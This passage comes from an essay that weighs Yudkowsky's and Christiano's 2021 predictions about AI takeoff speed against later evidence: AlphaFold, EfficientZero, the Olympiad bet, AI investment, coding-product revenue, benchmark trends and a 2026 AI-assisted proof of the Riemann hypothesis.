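Rob Bensinger of MIRI saw no reason for a general rule that first versions are weak. He argued that how much a prototype can do depends on the physics of that technology, and that we can learn almost nothing about the physics of minds from the history of steam engines and telescopes. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought the history still gave a starting point. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden leap in importance, he would start at 5% for AI and raise the figure only for a specific reason. Shah saw such a reason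 for the nuclear bomb, which used entirely new physics, but none for AI unless general intelligence was a different kind of thing from what neural networks already did. Bensinger thought human beings were reason enough, because general intelligence had already let them take over the world.

AlphaFold's history partly supports each side. The 2018 version, like the Wright Flyer, was a striking demonstration with limited practical use. But the aeroplane needed decades of work by many companies before it transformed travel, while the team that built the 2018 AlphaFold reached near-laboratory accuracy in protein prediction two years later.

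### Where does a field end?

After MIRI published the logs, a commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Christiano's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Powered flight had few researchers in 1903, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, had many more. If a small group built transformative AI with some new "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that AI had been crowded but Technology X had not, so no jump could count as evidence against the theory.

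Christiano replied that the boundary should follow the goal. Many people will pursue an obviously valuable goal, and they will try many methods. It would count against his view if a neglected method suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people cared about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He agreed that this happens sometimes, but thought it accounted for a small share of progress. He argued that new methods usually start out worse than old ones, and that in large fields people notice and invest in them well before they pull ahead.

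Christiano's rule of defining a field by its goal makes his theory easier to test, and it makes AlphaFold 2 a worse fit. The field defined this way had about a hundred research groups and a regular contest to compare them. It was tiny only if defined by its method, large neural networks that turn sequences directly into structures.

Christiano told the commenter that he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, as judged by his four-year doubling test, and 10 to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined. Given these probabilities, one jump in a moderately crowded field should shift his opinion only a little.

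### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a better counterexample, this time from AI research itself. EfficientZero, a program by university researchers, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. In his log with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view". He considered this line of research the most important for reaching human-level AI, and DeepMind had worked hard on it.

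The frame counts differ by a factor of 2,000, but MuZero also played better. Shah pointed out that EfficientZero's scores were about 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best when each method had 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky replied that the useful comparison was how many frames the older method would need to catch up. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many.

Christiano found a fourfold gain unremarkable. By his rough estimate, the best programs had become four times as efficient in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so another factor of four more or less continued the trend. MuZero had never held the record for learning from so few frames, which belonged to a small academic group. Simply combining that group's method with MuZero's would have beaten both. If DeepMind had tried at least as hard as the EfficientZero team and failed, he would have given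 a project like EfficientZero only a 10 to 20% chance of big progress.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's whole view depended on powerful AI coming from mainstream research, and Christiano agreed that something like this was essential to it. He placed AI work on a scale from neglected to crowded, with EfficientZero at the neglected end, the language models of 2021 much further along, and transformative AI far beyond them. He said that even those language models received at most a thousandth of the effort that went into semiconductors. Protein folding was presumably closer to EfficientZero than to semiconductors on this scale.

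On 5 November Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy asked why the argument had continued after Branwen's estimate. Yudkowsky accepted that it should have stopped there. He said a fourfold gain over two years was the normal speed of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano's view at all. By then Christiano had also found a new DeepMind paper with similar results. A DeepMind employee had told Beth Barnes, another participant, that the company had tried EfficientZero's main technique earlier and dropped it when it didn't help. According to the employee, DeepMind wasn't yet concentrating on learning from little data when it tried the technique.

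On 26 November Christiano argued that he deserved credit, because the gain had turned out smaller than Yudkowsky first thought, DeepMind had not fallen behind, and the company had apparently cared little about the measure. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point", meaning a little evidence in Christiano's favour. He added that most weeks look smooth even if progress is jerky, so Christiano should expect to collect many small points between Yudkowsky's rarer, larger ones. Christiano agreed that one result was weak evidence and that a fair test would need many results.

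## What each reading predicted for frontier AI, and what happened

AlphaFold 2 does little to settle the argument, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both allowed for jumps in small fields. They disagreed more about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, in which large companies compete to invest.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift that an event should cause:

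new odds = old odds × (chance on Yudkowsky's view / chance on Christiano's view)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a big jump in some small field within a few years has a 40% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 30% chance on Christiano's. Seeing one multiplies the odds in favor of Yudkowsky's view by 1.33, so a person who started at 50% for Yudkowsky should move to 57%. If a jump at the well-funded frontier has a 30% chance on Yudkowsky's view and a 5% chance on Christiano's, seeing one multiplies the odds by 6, and the same person should move from 50% to 86%.

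A period without a frontier jump is also evidence. On these numbers, the chance of no jump is 95% under Christiano's view and 70% under Yudkowsky's, a ratio of 1.36 in Christiano's favour. A few years without one would therefore cancel out the evidence from AlphaFold 2 for Yudkowsky's view.

### What they expected

The two men made these predictions in September 2021, mostly in passing:

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
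|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Steady improvement, with Codex's income starting below $10 million a year and then doubling yearly | Would not be very surprised by five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two |
| Investment | Rising rapidly, eventually to trillions of dollars | A single project costing over $50 billion would look a little like Christiano's world |
| Performance as models grow | Close to trend, with few large breaks | Occasional upward breaks when somebody has a big new idea |
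| Passing through the human range | Years, not decades, from ordinary to best human performance | An ever shorter time, as with Go compared to chess |

Christiano thought developers could reach human-level AI by making models like GPT-3 larger and perhaps changing what they were trained to do. Yudkowsky thought this would fail without another big insight.

Christiano named signs that would make him worry that Yudkowsky was right, including slow growth of the AI industry and AI that seemed very smart but added little economic value.

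### Why they struggled to bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky named, including benchmark scores, wages and the income from language models. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think he knew specific numbers. He expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which, just as he couldn't have picked out Go as one of them in 2015. Cotra suggested a bet on a basket of benchmarks, which Yudkowsky would win if enough of them beat the trend. Yudkowsky worried about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected developers to keep individual scores on trend by targeting them, even if the scores stopped meaning much.

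Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the present world fitted his own view, so both would start a forecast by extending recent trends or by asking superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Yudkowsky expected that if he predicted AI would pass from amateur to superhuman ever faster, Christiano would look up the data and extend the same trend, leaving them nothing to bet on. Christiano replied that if their methods agreed about everything before the end of the world, Yudkowsky couldn't claim the better track record.

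### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a question they disagreed on. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms early the next year in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level, under the contest's time limits, at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

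They staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had (16% to 8%), and one bit is a factor of two. Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if none did, because his probability for that outcome was about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (92% to 84%).

Some terms of the bet remained loose. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. On the page of a prediction market about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky also didn't want to lose over an existing AI challenge's rule that the program be publicly released beforehand.

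In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its model had solved five of the six problems, a gold-level score. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei on the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Some people doubted at first whether this met the terms, but the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and Christiano confirmed the result.

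Christiano did better on a harder question. He had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and both companies' systems failed to solve it in 2025. A DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level in 2024 did solve the sixth problem. But under Christiano's rule the third problem counted as the hardest that year, because of the branches of mathematics involved, and the system didn't solve that one.

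Christiano's loss of the bet is evidence more against slow timelines than against smooth takeoff. A commenter under the post observed that people had come to conflate the two because he seemed to believe in both. Christiano had said beforehand that the result would reveal little about progress in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem-proving and there was no trend to extend. Even so, he had said that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on where people put their effort than on smooth scaling. That shift multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the bet itself would justify.

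### Investment

Spending has moved in the direction Christiano expected. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $25 billion in 2021 and $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it planned to spend $175 to $185 billion that year, largely on servers and data centres. Christiano said in 2021 that he would consider things "crazy" when Google was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Alphabet's budget covers much more than that research, but the total is now approaching that amount.

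Whether anybody has passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion mark depends on what counts as a project. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. But Yudkowsky also described the mark as $50 billion invested in one model, and probably nobody has reached that. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so its total costs for the quarter were about $21 billion.

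Yudkowsky had said that $50 billion would be slight evidence for Christiano's view, and that $10 trillion would be evidence for it of perhaps 20 to 1. So far the evidence is at the weak end of that range. The pace of spending also fits Christiano's view. He had said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion within a year, and Alphabet planned to roughly double its spending in 2026.

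Christiano's prediction about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, failed badly. He expected competitors to erode its high prices and its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC. Between September 2021 and October 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about ninefold and TSMC's about 2.5-fold. Yudkowsky made no prediction, though he remarked that Nvidia's markup seemed out of place in the world Christiano described. Nvidia kept a large lead in a very lucrative market for years, which is some evidence against the idea that investment quickly closes such gaps.

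### Coding products

Christiano was right that coding assistants would improve through many versions, but his revenue estimate was much too low. GitHub began charging for Copilot, an assistant originally built on Codex, in June 2022. If its revenue had then followed the curve Christiano sketched for Codex, starting at $10 million a year and doubling annually, it would have reached $1 billion a year in early 2029. Anthropic announced that its coding product Claude Code alone had reached that rate in November 2025, about three years earlier than the curve implied and six months after the product's general release.

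Customers were already paying substantial sums for weaker assistants before Claude Code existed, as one would expect from Christiano's general argument. Microsoft, GitHub's owner, reported 1.3 million paying Copilot subscribers in January 2024, who would bring in $156 million a year at about $10 a month each.

Yudkowsky had said that if he were to bet on a jump in income, he would pick a lightly regulated product like Codex. He gets some credit for that, since income rose much faster than in Christiano's example. But he had also said that stagnation wouldn't greatly surprise him, and a forecaster who spreads his probability more widely earns less credit for any one outcome. Overall, judging by the income figures, Christiano did better on the sequence of products and Yudkowsky did slightly better on the speed.

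### Did capabilities break from the trend?

Outsiders cannot properly check Christiano's prediction about performance and model size, because the leading developers stopped publishing their models' sizes. Yudkowsky had doubted that anyone would release such data for expensive models. The best substitutes are trends in performance over time.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In 2024 and 2025 it doubled closer to every four months. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, also found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since around April 2024 as before.

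Over 24 months, a four-month doubling time gives six doublings, while the old seven-month one gives 3.4. The old trend would have needed another 18 months to make up the difference. Two years of faster progress therefore put AI about a year and a half ahead of trend, compared with a lead of roughly eight to ten years for AlphaFold 2 and Go. The more recent lead also built up over several models instead of arriving with one.

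Much of the acceleration came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released the first major one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Yudkowsky could call this training method the kind of new idea he expected larger models to need. But it was largely a change in the training objective, which Christiano had explicitly allowed for. The episode is a modest break in trend and fits Christiano's view somewhat better than Yudkowsky's.

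### Benchmarks that went from almost nothing to almost everything

Progress on some individual benchmarks looks much more abrupt. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best model scored about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025 and 31% in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September, as QbitAI reported. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, the leading models scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

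A steady improvement in ability can produce scores like these. A benchmark's problems tend to be of similar difficulty, so a model that is slightly too weak fails nearly all of them, and one that is slightly stronger than needed solves nearly all. A common way to allow for this is to convert the score p, as a fraction, into log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Under this model, equal gains in ability add equal amounts to L. The FrontierMath scores give L values of about −2.9, −0.8 and 3.7, so L rose by about 0.36 a month until January 2026 and 0.56 a month afterward. The last value is rough because Epoch revised the problem set during this period and because one problem changes L a lot when scores are near 100%. Still, the scores look like a fast trend that sped up by about half, with no single leap.

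ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge because the test was only eight months old and there was no earlier trend to compare the result with. Its designers had also chosen puzzles that models at the time failed, which partly explains the near-zero scores at launch. The result depended on the test setup too, since Astra scored 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup in the same month, so no single company dominated the way DeepMind had at CASP14.

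These results favour Christiano on how technology progresses, but they don't settle the dispute about effects, because Yudkowsky's position never required the underlying technology to jump. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 earns it a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress is the same.

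### The Riemann hypothesis

In September 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, before AI had much effect on economic growth, this would fit his view of AI progress better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three.

The proof came on 20 November 2026, when growth was far below 7%. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

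Yudkowsky had been vague about his own probability, giving about 40% for a proof before the end of the world if the world ended within five years, and 65% if it lasted longer. Since he expected no growth spurt first, those figures are roughly comparable with Christiano's one in three. The proof therefore favours Yudkowsky by between 1.2 and 2 to 1. It would be wrong to multiply this by his two-to-one gain from the Olympiad, because both results largely reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics.

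In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky called the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it as such in advance. He compared it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but shows that the process works. He thinks the methods should carry over to anything whose results can be tested, including improving AI itself. In 2021, though, he had warned that the hypothesis might be an unfairly easy target for existing methods that were still far from general intelligence.

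Williams, however, suggests that the ability may not extend much beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that powerful AI is probably close but considers it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before AI could act independently across the wider world.

The date surprised almost everyone. According to Yudkowsky, forecasters a week earlier had expected a proof around 2035, which would make it about nine years early, close to AlphaFold 2's lead over AlQuraishi's expectations. But a theorem is either proved or not, so there is no score to track over time, and there had been plenty of warning that AI mathematics was improving. Williams lists a somewhat famous conjecture of Paul Erdős that OpenAI resolved in May 2026, the Navier-Stokes problem in September and 706 results released together in October. Alpöge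 and a colleague had been working on a rival Navier-Stokes proof at the time.

Weaker results came first, and from more than one company, as Christiano would expect, but they came only months earlier, where he had usually imagined years. The pace of progress also supports Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass through the human range ever faster. In early 2022, OpenAI's theorem-prover was solving school competition problems, and less than five years later an AI helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. That also fits Christiano's prediction of years instead of decades.

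### The effect on output

AI has not yet moved the economy far from its trend. In November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2025.

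Yudkowsky expected this normal growth, but Christiano had given no date for the acceleration he predicted, so low growth in 2026 barely counts against him. AI that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis while adding well under 1% to output is stronger evidence against him, because it resembles his own description of a world in which AI seems very smart but isn't very useful. But he had also said that slow growth of the AI industry would favour Yudkowsky, and the industry has grown enormously.

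On the first night, Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly agreed on a clearer test. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI plainly caused such growth, he would accept it as the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.
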